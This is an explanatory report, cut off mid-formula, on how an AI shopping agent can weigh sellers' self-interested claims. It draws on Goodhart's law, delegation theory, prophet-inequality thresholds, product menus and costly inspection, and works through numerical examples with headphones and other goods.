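# How an AI agent should choose for its user when sellers optimize against it

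## The setting: a user, an AI agent and sellers who adapt

An AI shopping agent is a program, usually a large language model with access to a browser and a means of payment, that compares products and buys one for a person. Shoppers have begun to use these agents. Sellers write most of what an agent reads and want it to pick their products, so they have good reason to change what they write once they learn what it responds to. Economists have long studied versions of this problem, in which someone has to decide based on what an interested party tells them, as when an employer reads a CV or a regulator reads a company's own filings.

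### Who takes part

The user wants a suitable product at a good price, and knows their own tastes fairly well but little about the goods. The agent acts for the user, and its only information is what the user has told it and what it can read or look up. Each seller wants to make the sale and has far more information about its own product than the user or the agent has. In delegation theory, "the agent" is the party in the seller's position, but in this report "agent" always means the user's AI. "Proposer" means an informed, self-interested party that puts forward an option.

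The fourth party is the platform, the marketplace that hosts and ranks the listings. Its interests only partly match the user's. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a platform that hosts two of three competing products and earns a commission only on those two. In this model, the AI design that earns the platform the most can leave consumers as a group worse off than if there were no AI. Platforms can also block outside agents, as Amazon does, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

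Delegated buying became a consumer product in the autumn of 2026. Meta released its personal agent, Muse, on September 8, and OpenAI introduced a rival, Dots, later that month. By October 21, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. A quarter of them used it daily, most commonly for shopping, and the average purchase was over $200. The number of accounts overstates use, though. Some weeks after the launch, a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, according to internal data reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Dots reached OpenAI's $20-a-month plan worldwide on December 2. In one use described in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, Dots notices that a television the user bought a few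 weeks ago now costs $300 less, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

Shopping by AI agents has grown very fast from almost nothing. Angelo (2026), in *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*, reported that Cheq, a security company that verifies shopping agents, recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic over 45 days. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which the fraud-prevention company compiles from orders at the merchants it serves, put agent-placed orders around Black Friday at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. Yet both Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, and Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the same sales, put agents' share of online orders at well under 1%. Agents' orders averaged $218 in Forter's data, compared with $98 for people buying directly. In the last week of November, Muse placed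 53% of agent orders, xAI's Grok 19% and ChatGPT 18%, so a seller would need to understand only three agents to cover 90% of this small market.

The analysis assumes that the agent is loyal, meaning that it picks whatever it estimates to be best for its user and has no stake in which seller wins. The products now on sale may not meet this assumption. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta promised at launch to keep Muse conversations away from advertising, but Osmonbekov reported that Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Such a fee gives Meta an interest in the purchase going ahead and, if the fee ever differs between sellers, in which seller makes the sale. This incentive is not evidence that Muse steers anyone. A disloyal agent is a different problem, because a better rule for weighing sellers' claims does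 not help a user whose agent works for somebody else. The remedies for disloyalty (disclosure of fees, audits, liability) belong to law and contract.

### Who controls the evidence

When the agent reads a product page, some of the evidence comes directly from the seller, including the description, the photographs, the list of features and perhaps reviews from customers who received a gift card for writing them. Other evidence comes from the platform, such as the product's position in the search results, a "best seller" badge or the average star rating. A third kind comes from parties with no stake in the sale. For example, a testing laboratory publishes measurements, a public register lists safety recalls, and a payment company could compile how often buyers return a product.

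How easily a seller can change a piece of evidence matters more than who publishes it. A platform calculates the star rating, but the seller may have solicited the reviews behind it. The platform also ranks the results, but often gives the top position to whoever paid for it. Such evidence therefore counts as a seller-controlled signal, which is any evidence that the seller can write, inflate, select or withhold. An independent signal is evidence that the seller cannot change, or can change only with great effort or expense. Return rates are an imperfect example, because a seller can lower them by making better headphones or by making returns a nuisance, but both are harder than rewriting a product description.

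The seller sets the price but also has to honour it, so a low price, unlike a glowing description, costs the seller money on every sale. Price also matters directly to the user, whether or not it indicates quality. Sellers can still obscure a price with fees and conditions, and Ning (2026) warns in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* that AI buyers may change sellers' incentives to do so, as well as what people end up buying.

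How much sellers can gain from this depends on how much the agent relies on their pages, and at present it relies on them heavily. About 80% of the agent orders that Forter counted in the last week of November went through the store's own pages, with the agent browsing and filling in forms as a person would. The rest used a commerce protocol, which gives the agent direct access to the store's checkout. In early September, before Forter had detected any Muse orders, store pages accounted for only 15% of agent orders.

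### The order of moves and Goodhart's law

The developer first sets the agent's rule for choosing, either by writing it down or, more often, by training a model whose learned behavior amounts to one. Sellers then find out what the agent picks from their own sales or by sending it test queries. They adjust their pages and prices in response, and the agent applies the same rule to the new versions.

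Sellers have already started to adapt. Guo and colleagues note that retailers edit their websites to show up better in AI recommendations. Search Engine Journal's *How AI Shopping Agents Decide Which Products to Recommend* (2026) advertised a webinar that offered to teach retailers to measure how often AI recommends each of their products, and which language to use on the page. The advertisement doesn't prove that the method works, but it does suggest that sellers will pay attention to an agent's choices.

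Sellers can adapt without deceit. In the model that Guo and colleagues analyse, the agent sees the true value of every product, so sellers have nothing to fake, but they still set their prices in anticipation of the agent's rule, which can hurt the buyer. Unaided shoppers in the model give too little weight to differences in quality, and this holds prices down. An agent gives those differences their full weight, and when the platform hosts the high- and middle-quality products, their prices can rise. Real agents cannot see true value, so sellers can adjust the evidence as well as the price.

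Goodhart's law describes what happens to that evidence. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Similarly, a product's description may predict its quality quite well while no purchase depends on it. Once an agent buys based on the description, sellers put effort into the description instead of the product, and the prediction weakens. How far it weakens depends on the signal's manipulability, which is how much the signal changes, relative to the true differences behind it, when a decision depends on it. Adjectives are highly manipulable, and return rates are much less so.

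### Three pairs of headphones

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A user asks an agent for headphones for a noisy commute, and three pairs are on sale at the same price. The agent reads each seller's description and scores from 0 to 10 how well the pair, as described, would suit this user. The agent also has a return rate for each pair, which a payment company compiles across many shops.

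| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Description score before sellers adapt | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Description score after sellers adapt | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Independent return rate | 7% | 6% | 15% |
| True worth to this user | $120 | $105 | $70 |
| User's gain (worth minus price) | $40 | $25 | −$10 |

A pair's true worth is what the user would pay for it after wearing it for a year, which nobody can see at the time of purchase. If the agent could see it, the agent would choose pair A and the user would gain $40. This outcome is called the first best. No realistic rule reaches it every time, but the shortfall from $40 measures how much a rule costs the user.

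Pair B has slightly fewer returns than pair A even though A suits this user better. Return rates average over all buyers, and most of them do not want headphones for a train. This independent evidence is hard to fake, but it is only a rough guide to what suits this user. The agent might learn about noise on a commute from the description. Nobody would need to read descriptions if independent evidence were as informative as honest sellers' evidence.

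Suppose the agent multiplies the description score by some weight, subtracts the return rate in percentage points, and buys the pair with the highest total. Prices are equal here, so they don't affect the choice. With a weight of 10 and unadapted descriptions, the totals for A, B and C are 73, 54 and 15, so the agent buys A. After the sellers adapt, the totals are 83, 74 and 85, so the agent buys C and the user loses $10.

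Discounting a signal means giving it less weight to allow for manipulation. With a weight of 3, the adapted descriptions give totals of 20, 18 and 15, and the agent buys A again. Ignoring a signal means giving it zero weight, whatever its content. Only the return rate then counts, and the agent buys B, for a gain of $25. A suspicious agent that marked pair C down for a boastful description would still be using the description rather than ignoring it, and C's seller could respond by writing more modestly.

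Discounting does best on these figures, but they cover only one round of rewriting by the sellers. If B's seller raises its description from 8 to 9, B's total becomes 21, passing A's 20. If all three sellers go up to 10, the totals are 23, 24 and 15, and B wins again. The user then gets the same $25 that ignoring would have brought, and the sellers have spent money on rewriting, which they may recover through higher prices.

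Ignoring a signal means giving it zero weight, which is one of the options open to a developer who discounts it. A developer who could foresee every seller's response and choose the best weight would therefore never do worse than by ignoring the signal. Ignoring it is justified only if the best weight is zero or the developer cannot find a better one and hold to it.

### Commitment, and what can undo it

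Holding to a weight is hard. If agents made most purchases and all of them ignored descriptions, rewriting would no longer win sales. Sellers would stop paying for it, and the scores would drift back towards 8, 6 and 3. The descriptions would then be honest, and they would point to pair A, which is worth $15 more to the user than B. The agent would do better to read them for this one purchase, but if agents did so regularly, sellers would start rewriting again.

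Commitment means fixing a decision rule before sellers act and keeping to it even when departing from it would give a better result in a particular case. It matters as much for discounting a signal as for ignoring it, because a weight that a developer sets low to discourage inflation will look too low as soon as sellers inflate the signal less.

A human shopper would find it almost impossible to commit to ignoring a seller's description, because it is on the screen, reading it takes no effort, and the purchase is a one-off. A developer can have the software delete the description before the model receives the page, so that it can't sway the model. The same code also runs in every purchase, so the developer can weigh a loss of $15 today against the rule's effect on sellers across millions of orders. Instructing the model to ignore text it still reads is a weaker commitment, because the seller's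 wording may influence it anyway. Deletion may also be awkward for agents that work through the store's own pages, which place most of the orders, because they have to read much of the seller's text to find the checkout.

Updates can undo a commitment without anyone deciding to. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that within about a month, OpenAI began routing Dots' tasks among different underlying models, moved some tasks to GPT-6.1 Terra, and then released two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. A rule in separate code would survive such changes, but a weighting that exists only in a model's learned behavior might not. Sellers who had adapted to the old model would also start testing the new one.

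Users can undo it too. American subscribers can have a Dot check out for them but still approve every purchase, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). In the model by Guo and colleagues, approval does no harm because the consumer refuses only purchases that would leave them worse off. A real user might open pair C's page when asked to approve a purchase, like the seller's description, and ask for C instead. The purchase would then depend on the description that the agent ignored. This drawback is hardly a reason to abolish approval, which has obvious value as a check on the agent's mistakes.

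Sellers respond only to what they can observe. If they cannot tell that an agent follows a rule of ignoring descriptions, they have no reason to stop inflating them, and the rule protects the user without changing sellers' behaviour. Market concentration helps, since a rule in Muse alone would govern about half of the agent orders on Forter's network, and sellers could probably infer it from sales or test queries. But as long as people place more than 99% of online orders, sellers will keep writing descriptions for people, and an agent that ignores those descriptions can protect its user from the inflation but do very little to deter it.

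## Fixing in advance which offers are acceptable, when offers can be checked

An agent needs a seller's description less when it can check the offer itself. It can often verify a price, a delivery date or a laboratory's noise measurement before it pays. The seller still has an advantage, because it knows everything it could offer and proposes whatever suits it best. The theory of delegation deals with how far an acceptance rule can limit that advantage. An acceptance rule, such as a user's spending limit, is fixed in advance and determines which proposed options the agent may take.

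### Delegation without payments

The economist Bengt Holmström began this theory in a doctoral thesis in the late 1970s. In his model, a decision-maker has to choose a point on a scale, but only another party knows which point would be best. The decision-maker cannot pay the informed party for choosing well, and can only fix a set of permitted points from which that party picks its favorite. Holmström mostly studied sets that are unbroken intervals, and showed that the informed party should have less discretion the further its interests are from the decision-maker's.

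Suppose a user needs somewhere between 0 and 100 gigabytes of cloud storage, with every amount equally likely, and only the provider can tell how much. Too much storage is as bad as too little, and the harm grows with the square of the error. The provider always wants to sell 20 gigabytes more than the user needs. The agent's best rule is to accept any plan up to 80 gigabytes. This cap changes the outcome only when the user needs more than 60, and the average need is then 80. If the provider wanted to sell 40 gigabytes too many, the best cap would be 60. If it wanted to oversell by 50 or more, the agent would do best to ignore the provider and buy 50.

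Economists call this pattern the "ally principle", but it has exceptions. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2008) points to later work in which the best permitted set has gaps, and a closer ally may then deserve less freedom.

Armstrong and Vickers's own model is closer to shopping, because the choice is among separate projects instead of points on a scale. Each project has one value for the decision-maker and another for the proposer. The decision-maker can check both values for the proposed project, but never learns which other projects were available. Armstrong and Vickers had merger policy in mind, where a regulator sees the merger that two companies propose but not the alternatives they considered.

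They found that the decision-maker should refuse some projects that would leave it better off. Suppose it has been accepting every project of positive value and starts refusing those that are barely worth having. It loses almost nothing when such a project is the only one available. When the proposer has another acceptable project, it has to propose that one instead, which is usually worth more to the decision-maker. The rule should be strictest for the projects the proposer likes most, because it would choose those over the most alternatives. Under fairly mild conditions, the rule should also be stricter when the proposer has more projects to choose from.

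This changes if the proposer has to work to find projects. The decision-maker may then want to accept some projects that leave it slightly worse off, because a proposer who expects refusals will not bother to search.

### How well shopping fits the model

In shopping, the user's agent sets the rule, and the seller or platform is the proposer. The user's value is what the product is worth to them minus its price. The proposer's value is its profit or commission, which the user has no reason to care about.

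Delegation theory is useful when one party selects from options that the agent does not see. For example, a brand with forty models may answer a query with one of them, or a marketplace may rank thousands of listings for an agent that reads only the first few. The headphones example is a poor fit because each seller has only one pair and so cannot hold back a better one. An agent that could check the true worth of all three pairs would buy the best.

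The model also requires the agent to know the value of whatever the seller proposes. Bechtel and Dughmi (2020), in *Delegated Stochastic Probing*, defend this assumption by arguing that many proposals come with easily verified proof, such as a job applicant's CV. The assumption is reasonable for a cable's length or a flight's arrival time, but much less so for how comfortable headphones are after an hour. Offers whose value the agent cannot check need different rules.

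Prices are another difficulty, because delegation theory rules out payments that depend on the proposal, but a shop sets its own prices. The worked example below shows how much this could cost the user.

### A threshold on the user's value

Armstrong and Vickers looked for the best rule, which depends on details that an agent may not know. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, instead asked how much of the first best a simple rule can guarantee.

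In the main model, the proposer has a fixed number of options, drawn independently. Each has a value for the user and a value for the proposer, and the two may be related in any way. The agent knows how many options there are and how likely different user values are, but not the actual values. It announces a threshold for the user's value. The proposer, who sees everything, then puts forward one option, and the agent checks its value to the user and accepts it if it meets the threshold. If the agent accepts nothing, the user and the proposer both get zero.

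Kleinberg and Kleinberg proved that there is always a threshold that gives the user, on average, at least half of the first best. The threshold applies only to an offer's value to the user, so the agent ignores the seller's profit, what the seller says about its profit, and any claim that the item is the best in the range.

A longer conversation with the seller would not improve on a suitable acceptance rule. Any procedure, however long, has a set of options it could end up choosing when the seller responds in its own interest. If the agent instead announced that set as acceptable and invited a single proposal, the result would be the same, because the seller would propose the option it would have obtained through the longer procedure. However, the acceptable set may have to depend on the seller's profit as well as the user's value, so a threshold on the user's value alone can fall short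 of the best rule.

The proof of the one-half guarantee comes from an older gambling problem. A gambler sees random prizes one at a time and must take or reject each before seeing the next. A "prophet inequality" is a bound on how well the gambler can do compared with a prophet who sees every prize in advance. If the prizes are the seller's options, with the seller's favorite first, a gambler who takes the first prize above a threshold gets the same option that the seller would propose under that threshold. The seller's interests matter only because they determine the order, and the gambler's guarantee holds for every order.

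### Why the guarantee is one half

The threshold is θ, and p is the chance that at least one option meets it. An option's excess is how far its value is above θ, or zero if it falls short. S is the sum of the options' average excesses.

The best option is worth no more than θ plus the sum of the excesses, so the first best is at most θ + S.

The seller earns something on any sale, so it will propose an option that meets the threshold whenever one exists. The user then receives at least θ, and this minimum contributes p × θ to the user's average payoff.

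The user also gets some of the excess. When only one option meets the threshold, the seller has to propose it, and the user receives its full excess. For any given option, the chance that all the others fall short is at least 1 − p, which is the chance that every option falls short. Since the options are independent, this chance does not depend on how good the given option is. These cases therefore contribute at least (1 − p) × S, and the user's average is at least

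p × θ + (1 − p) × S.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg set θ at the median of the best option's value, so that p is one half. The expression then equals half of θ + S, which is at least half of the first best. (If values can bunch at a single number, the agent may have to choose between accepting and refusing options exactly at the threshold.)

*Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) gets the same guarantee with another threshold, setting θ equal to S to balance the two terms. The expression then equals θ for any p, and θ is again half of θ + S.

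No yes-or-no rule can guarantee the user more than half of what a buyer who saw every product's value would get. Suppose one product is always worth $1 to the user, and a second is worth $100 with a chance of 1% and otherwise nothing. The seller earns more on the first. A buyer who saw both values would average $1.99. If the agent accepts the first product, the seller always proposes it and the user gets $1. If the agent refuses it, only the second is left, which is also worth $1 on average. To get $1.99, the agent would have to accept the first product only when the second is worthless, but it can't see the second when the seller proposes the first. Bechtel and Dughmi also studied rules that accept some proposals at random, which do much better in some cases but still guarantee only half in the worst case.

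The guarantee improves when the seller's interests are unrelated to the user's. If the options are also independent draws from the same continuous distribution, Kleinberg and Kleinberg showed that a threshold θ secures 1 − 1/e of the first best, or about 63%. They set θ so that the probability that no option passes is 1/e, or about 37%, which means the user gets at least θ with a probability of 63%. For any value y above θ, the chance that the seller's proposal exceeds y is also at least 63% of the chance that the best option does. The seller's choice among the passing options is effectively random, so the chance that its proposal exceeds y is 63% of the chance that a typical passing option does. Each of the n options passes with a probability below 1/n, so this is at least 63% of n times the chance that a single option exceeds y. The chance that the best option exceeds y is at most n times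 that single-option chance.

Here too, no rule based only on the user's value can guarantee more. If the agent could also verify the seller's profit, and required the offers that earn the seller most to be worth more to the user, the guarantee would approach 74.5% as the number of options grew.

### Three options worked through

Suppose one seller has three products, and each product's net value to the user is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best of the three is worth 0.75 on average, which is the first best.

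If the seller's interests are unrelated to the user's and there is no rule, the seller in effect proposes a random product, worth 0.50 on average. With a threshold t, at least one product passes with probability 1 − t³, and a random passing product is worth (1 + t)/2 on average. The user's average is these two numbers multiplied together, which is highest at a threshold of about 0.455. At that threshold, at least one product passes 91% of the time and a random passing product is worth 0.73 on average, so the user gets about 0.66.

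A directly opposed seller proposes the acceptable product that is worst for the user. Without a rule, the user gets the lowest of the three values, which averages 0.25. With the threshold at 0.455, exactly one product passes 34% of the time, and its value averages 0.73. Two pass 41% of the time, and the worse of them averages 0.64. All three pass 16% of the time, and the worst averages 0.59. Overall, the user gets about 0.60 on average.

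| Threshold | Chance that nothing passes | User's average, unrelated seller | User's average, opposed seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.455 (best for an unrelated seller) | 9% | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 0.53 (best for an opposed seller) | 15% | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 0.72 (used to prove the 1 − 1/e guarantee) | 37% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 0.79 (the median, used to prove the one-half guarantee) | 50% | 0.45 | 0.44 |

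The median threshold of 0.79 secures more than half of the first best, as proved. But against an unrelated seller it does worse than having no rule, because the user ends up with nothing half the time. A developer who has better information about the options should not take the threshold from a worst-case proof. The balanced threshold from Abdi and colleagues, which has the same worst-case guarantee, is about 0.451 in this example and does almost as well as the best threshold.

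The agent loses little by not knowing the seller's interests. With a threshold of 0.455, the user would get within about 0.01 of what the best threshold would give, whether the seller's interests were unrelated to the user's or opposed to them. Knowing the seller's exact profit on each product would add little. If profits are also spread evenly from 0 to 1 and are unrelated to the user's values, the optimality condition in Armstrong and Vickers gives a threshold that rises from 0 for a product on which the seller earns nothing to 0.59 for the most profitable one. The user then gets 0.67 instead of 0.66. To gain that 0.01, the agent would need a reliable figure for the seller's profit, which the seller would have an incentive to understate.

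The threshold also depends on the agent sticking to it. When no product reaches 0.455, the best one available is still worth 0.34 on average, but a seller that expected the agent to settle for it could hold back its acceptable products. In practice, the user can usually look in another shop, so they lose less by refusing than they do in the model, which justifies a higher threshold.

Prices are a more serious problem. Suppose the values in the example are what the user would gain at the lowest price the seller would accept. A seller that knows the threshold, and can set a price for this one buyer, will raise the price until the user's gain only just meets it. The user then gains exactly the threshold, t, whenever an option passes. At a threshold of 0.455, the user's average gain falls from 0.66 to 0.41, and even the best threshold, 0.63, yields only 0.47. The one-half guarantee no longer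 holds, because its proof relied on the user keeping any gain above t when only one option passed. A shop could raise its price for a single user this way if it negotiates with the agent or personalizes its discounts, but not if it posts the same price for everyone.

The agent also has to know roughly how values are distributed. With a single proposer and no such knowledge, no rule can guarantee any fixed share of the first best, as Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) note in their reading list, *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*. An agent's developer could estimate the distribution from past purchases. *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice*, by Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues, studies a buyer that learns this way while dealing repeatedly with the same proposer. It covers both shortsighted proposers and farsighted ones, who might hold back good offers early on to keep the threshold low.

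### What competing sellers add

Competition between sellers can partly replace knowledge of the distribution. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) models several proposers, each with their own options, and a decision-maker who takes the best proposal. A seller earns nothing unless the agent picks its offer. If the sellers know each other's options, the one with the best product has to offer the user at least as much value as the runner-up's best product would, and it can serve its own interests only in choosing among offers that do so.

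If two sellers each have three products like those in the example, the less valuable of the two sellers' best products averages 0.64. The user therefore gets at least 0.64 on average without any threshold, even if both sellers' interests are directly opposed to the user's. A single opposed seller would have left the user with 0.25. The first best with six products is 0.86. With five such sellers, the user gets at least 0.87, and the first best is 0.94.

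This protection depends on the sellers being evenly matched. If one seller's products are far better than everyone else's, the runner-up puts little pressure on it. Hajiaghayi and colleagues showed that a rule that doesn't use knowledge of the distribution can then lose nearly everything, while a rule that does use it again guarantees only one half.

The outcome also depends on what sellers know about each other. When each knows only how its rivals' options are distributed, in some cases every seller proposes the product that is worst for the user, and none gains by changing its offer alone. Online shops can look up each other's listings and prices, so ordinary retail may be close to the favorable case, in which sellers know each other's options. Offers made privately to one user's agent would be further from it.

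*Efficient Multi-Agent Delegated Search* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2025) gives a more encouraging result for sellers who cannot see each other's options. When the sellers are alike, the share of the first best that the decision-maker can get approaches 100% as their number grows. Surprisingly, little of this improvement comes from direct competition between the sellers.

The example suggests how that is possible. Suppose ten sellers each have three products, and the agent sets a threshold of 0.85. Each seller has two or more acceptable products only about 6% of the time, so it rarely has a choice of which to propose, but the chance that no seller has an acceptable product is below 1%. If every seller ignored its rivals and proposed its worst acceptable product, the agent could still get about 0.95 by picking the best proposal, compared with a first best of 0.97.

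An agent that can collect offers from many similar sellers is therefore much less vulnerable to selective proposals than one that relies on a single seller. Ten listings from one marketplace do not count as ten proposers, because the marketplace selected them all and has its own interests.

### Searching at a cost and buying a bundle

Kleinberg and Kleinberg analyze a version of the problem in which both sides know what each option would be worth, but the proposer has to pay to find out whether an option is feasible. For example, a comparison service might have to contact a shop to learn whether an item is in stock. A threshold still guarantees half of the first best, with search costs deducted from both the result and the first best. The threshold applies to an adjusted value, which is the user's value minus the ratio of the checking cost to the chance that the option is feasible. If an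 item is worth $50, a check costs $1, and there is a 20% chance that the item is in stock, the adjusted value is $50 − $1/0.2 = $45.

In the 2020 model by Bechtel and Dughmi, the proposer is limited both in which options it may investigate and in which combinations it may propose. Their example is a recruitment agency that can interview only so many candidates and must assemble a team. They proved that, for many kinds of limit, the decision-maker can secure a constant share of the first best. That share is the product of two factors, one for delegating the choice and one for having to plan the search in advance.

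Bundles need more than a separate threshold for each item, because a seller can fill the bundle with the items it prefers to sell. In an example from Abdi and colleagues, here put into dollars, the user can take any two of three accessories. Two are worth $10 each, and the third has a one in four chance of being worth $120 and is otherwise worth nothing. The seller earns more on either of the $10 items, so it always proposes those two and the user gets $20. If the agent accepts at most one $10 item, the seller will add the third accessory whenever it is worth having. This raises the user's average to $40, while the best possible average is $47.50.

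Abdi and colleagues generalized this idea of reserving places. They proved that a suitable rule secures half of the first best, the same share as for a single purchase, when the limits on a bundle form a matroid (for example, "any three items" or "at most one item from each category"). The best previous guarantee was a quarter.

A fixed budget for items with different prices is generally not a matroid, because one expensive item can crowd out several cheap ones. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe work from 2025 by Banihashem and colleagues, who showed that a constant share is still possible under any limit that allows every part of an allowed bundle. The gambler in the prophet problem has no such guarantee, so the two problems differ here. The 2025 work guaranteed a share of only about 11%. In *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds*, Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) raised this to just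 over 41% and proved that no rule can guarantee more than about 48%. They also showed that a single threshold on the bundle's total value guarantees 30%. A developer might well prefer that simpler rule, since these are worst-case figures and ordinary cases can be far from the worst, as the three-option example shows.

These results for bundles assume that a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values, and that knowing one item's value doesn't help predict another's. A pair of headphones and a case made to fit them violate the first assumption, since the case is worth little without the headphones.

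## Offers whose quality cannot be seen: exclusions, inspection and warranties

A threshold on the user's value works only if the agent can see that value before it pays, and with headphones it usually can't. Delegation theorists often assume that the value is visible because buyers discover false claims when they use the product, which damages the seller's reputation. Hajiaghayi and Shin point out that this assumption is often unrealistic when the two sides deal only once or when verification is expensive. An agent that buys from an unfamiliar shop may face both problems.

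### Ruling products out in advance

An agent can refuse certain products no matter what the seller says about them. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024) analyzes a decision-maker who never learns any option's value and knows only how likely each one is to be good. The decision-maker announces which options are permitted, and the informed party picks its favorite among them. In one example, a company sets a budget and lets a technician choose the equipment.

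In shopping, the agent would tell a shop which of the shop's models it is willing to buy. The shop's payoff from a sale is the user's gain plus a bonus, such as a higher margin. The bonus differs between models, and the agent knows what it is for each. The shop benefits from the user's gain because satisfied customers return fewer products and buy again.

Suppose the shop sells three models. The first two each have an even chance of leaving the user $40 better off, and otherwise bring no gain. The third always leaves the user $5 better off. The shop's bonus is zero on the first model, $10 on the second and $60 on the third. If the agent allows all three, the shop always sells the third and the user gains $5. If the agent excludes the third, the shop sells a model that brings the $40 gain whenever it has one, and the user gains $30 on average. If the user always got the best of the three models,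 the average gain would be $31.25. The agent ignores everything the shop writes but still benefits from what the shop knows, because the shop's choice between the first two models depends on which one suits the user.

This benefit disappears when the bonuses differ by more than the user's gains do. Suppose each of ten models has a one in ten chance of bringing the user $40 and otherwise brings nothing, and the shop's bonus rises by $50 from each model to the next. The shop then sells the highest-bonus model on any menu, and the user averages $4. At least one of the ten models is good 65% of the time, so the first best averages $26. The gap widens without limit as models are added, so no menu can guarantee a fixed share of the first best. If the agent could see values, a threshold of $40 would secure the full $26.

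Khodabakhsh and colleagues therefore compare simple menus with the best menu. They prove that if the models' values are independent, a cap on the bonus, which excludes every model whose bonus is above some level, can always secure at least a third of what the best menu would bring. In the ten-model example the best menu brings $4, so the guaranteed minimum is only $1.33. The guarantee fails if the shop has an alternative that the agent cannot forbid and whose worth varies, such as selling its stock elsewhere.

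A cap can fall short of the best menu because it cannot exclude a bad model and still allow a good one with a higher bonus. Choosing models individually avoids this, but a brand with forty models has more than a trillion possible menus and only about forty caps. Khodabakhsh and colleagues proved that finding the best menu is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their proof uses the puzzle of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each number becomes a model with a small chance of helping the user and a small chance of hurting them, with the chances set so that finding the best menu also solves the puzzle.

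Bowers, Garbea and colleagues (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes via Utility Alignment*, have since found an efficient method that comes as close to the best menu as the developer wants. They showed that under the best menu, the tenth of cases that are worst for the shop account for at most a fifth of the user's total gain, so the method can be imprecise about those cases without losing much. With the ten models, though, better computation doesn't help, because even the best menu is worth only $4. To do better, the agent has to learn something about the product itself.

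### Paying to check a proposal

In *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025), the proposer may lie about an option's value. The decision-maker can pay to learn the true value or take the option unchecked.

Suppose a marketplace lists 100 products. Each has a 1% chance of being worth $100 to the user and is otherwise worth nothing, and checking one costs $1. If the agent searches on its own, each check costs as much as it brings in on average, so its best option is to take one product unchecked, for an average of $1. If it instead asks the marketplace to name a product and buys only if a check confirms that it is worth $100, it nets $99 whenever such a product exists. There is at least one such product 63% of the time, so the user gains about $63 on average.

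Checking every proposal can be wasteful too. If a cable is certain to be worth $10 and a test costs $10, an agent that always tests before buying leaves its user with no net gain.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues combine the two approaches. Let M be the highest average value of any single product. Let N be the average, across possible outcomes, of the best product's value minus the cost of checking it (or zero if no product is worth checking). If the agent buys the product with the highest average value without checking it, it gets M on average. If it asks for a proposal, checks it, and accepts only when the value minus the checking cost meets a threshold, it gets at least N/2 on average, by the same argument that gave one half when values were visible. The agent uses the first approach if M is larger than N/2, and the second otherwise.

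No rule can guarantee more than M + N. Suppose the agent buys a product after making at least one check that cost as much as checking that product. Its net gain is then at most the product's value minus the cost of checking that product, and such purchases contribute at most N in total. The other purchases rely at least partly on the proposer's word. If the proposer prefers products that cost little to check, its word may carry no information about the value of the product bought, so these purchases contribute at most M. Since M + N is never more than three times the larger of M and N/2, the simple rule guarantees at least a third of what the best rule could guarantee.

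The one-third figure is again a share of what the best available rule achieves, because no rule can guarantee a fixed share of the first best once checks cost money. The figure assumes that asking for a proposal is free. If every check costs the same, the share rises to one half.

An example from Hajiaghayi and colleagues, with dollar figures added, shows how the simple rule can fall short. Two products are free to check, and each has a 1% chance of being worth $100. A third is certainly worth $1 but would cost $1 to check. The best plan is to check the first two and, if both are worthless, buy the third unchecked, which brings $2.97 on average. Under the simple rule, M is $1 and N/2 is slightly less, so the agent buys one product unchecked and gets $1 on average. A developer should therefore let the agent buy a product unchecked after checking others, instead of making it choose between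 checking and buying unchecked at the start.

### Three sellers competing for one sale

When several sellers compete, the agent must also decide whose claim to check. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) solves this problem for a decision-maker with one prize to award, such as a government choosing a town for a new hospital. Every candidate wants the prize, and only that candidate knows how much good it would do there. The decision-maker can pay to learn the truth about a candidate but cannot charge for the prize. In shopping, the prize is the sale, and the results apply when prices are fixed.

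Under the best rule, the decision-maker chooses one favored candidate and a threshold, then subtracts the cost of checking each candidate's claim from the value claimed. If no other candidate's result exceeds the threshold, the favored candidate wins without a check. Otherwise the decision-maker checks the candidate with the highest result, who wins if the claim is true.

Suppose sellers X, Y and Z each offer one product. The agent knows the range of the user's possible gain from each product from independent signals such as return rates, and every value in that range is equally likely.

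| | Seller X | Seller Y | Seller Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's possible gain | $10 to $60 | $0 to $50 | $0 to $50 |
| Average gain | $35 | $25 | $25 |
| Cost of a check | $9 | $4 | $1 |
| Break-even value | $31 | $16 | $9 |

A seller's break-even value, s, answers a practical question. If a rival offers a net gain of s, is it better to buy from this seller unchecked, or to check and take the better of the two? At the break-even value the two are equally good:

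average of t = average of max(t − c, s),

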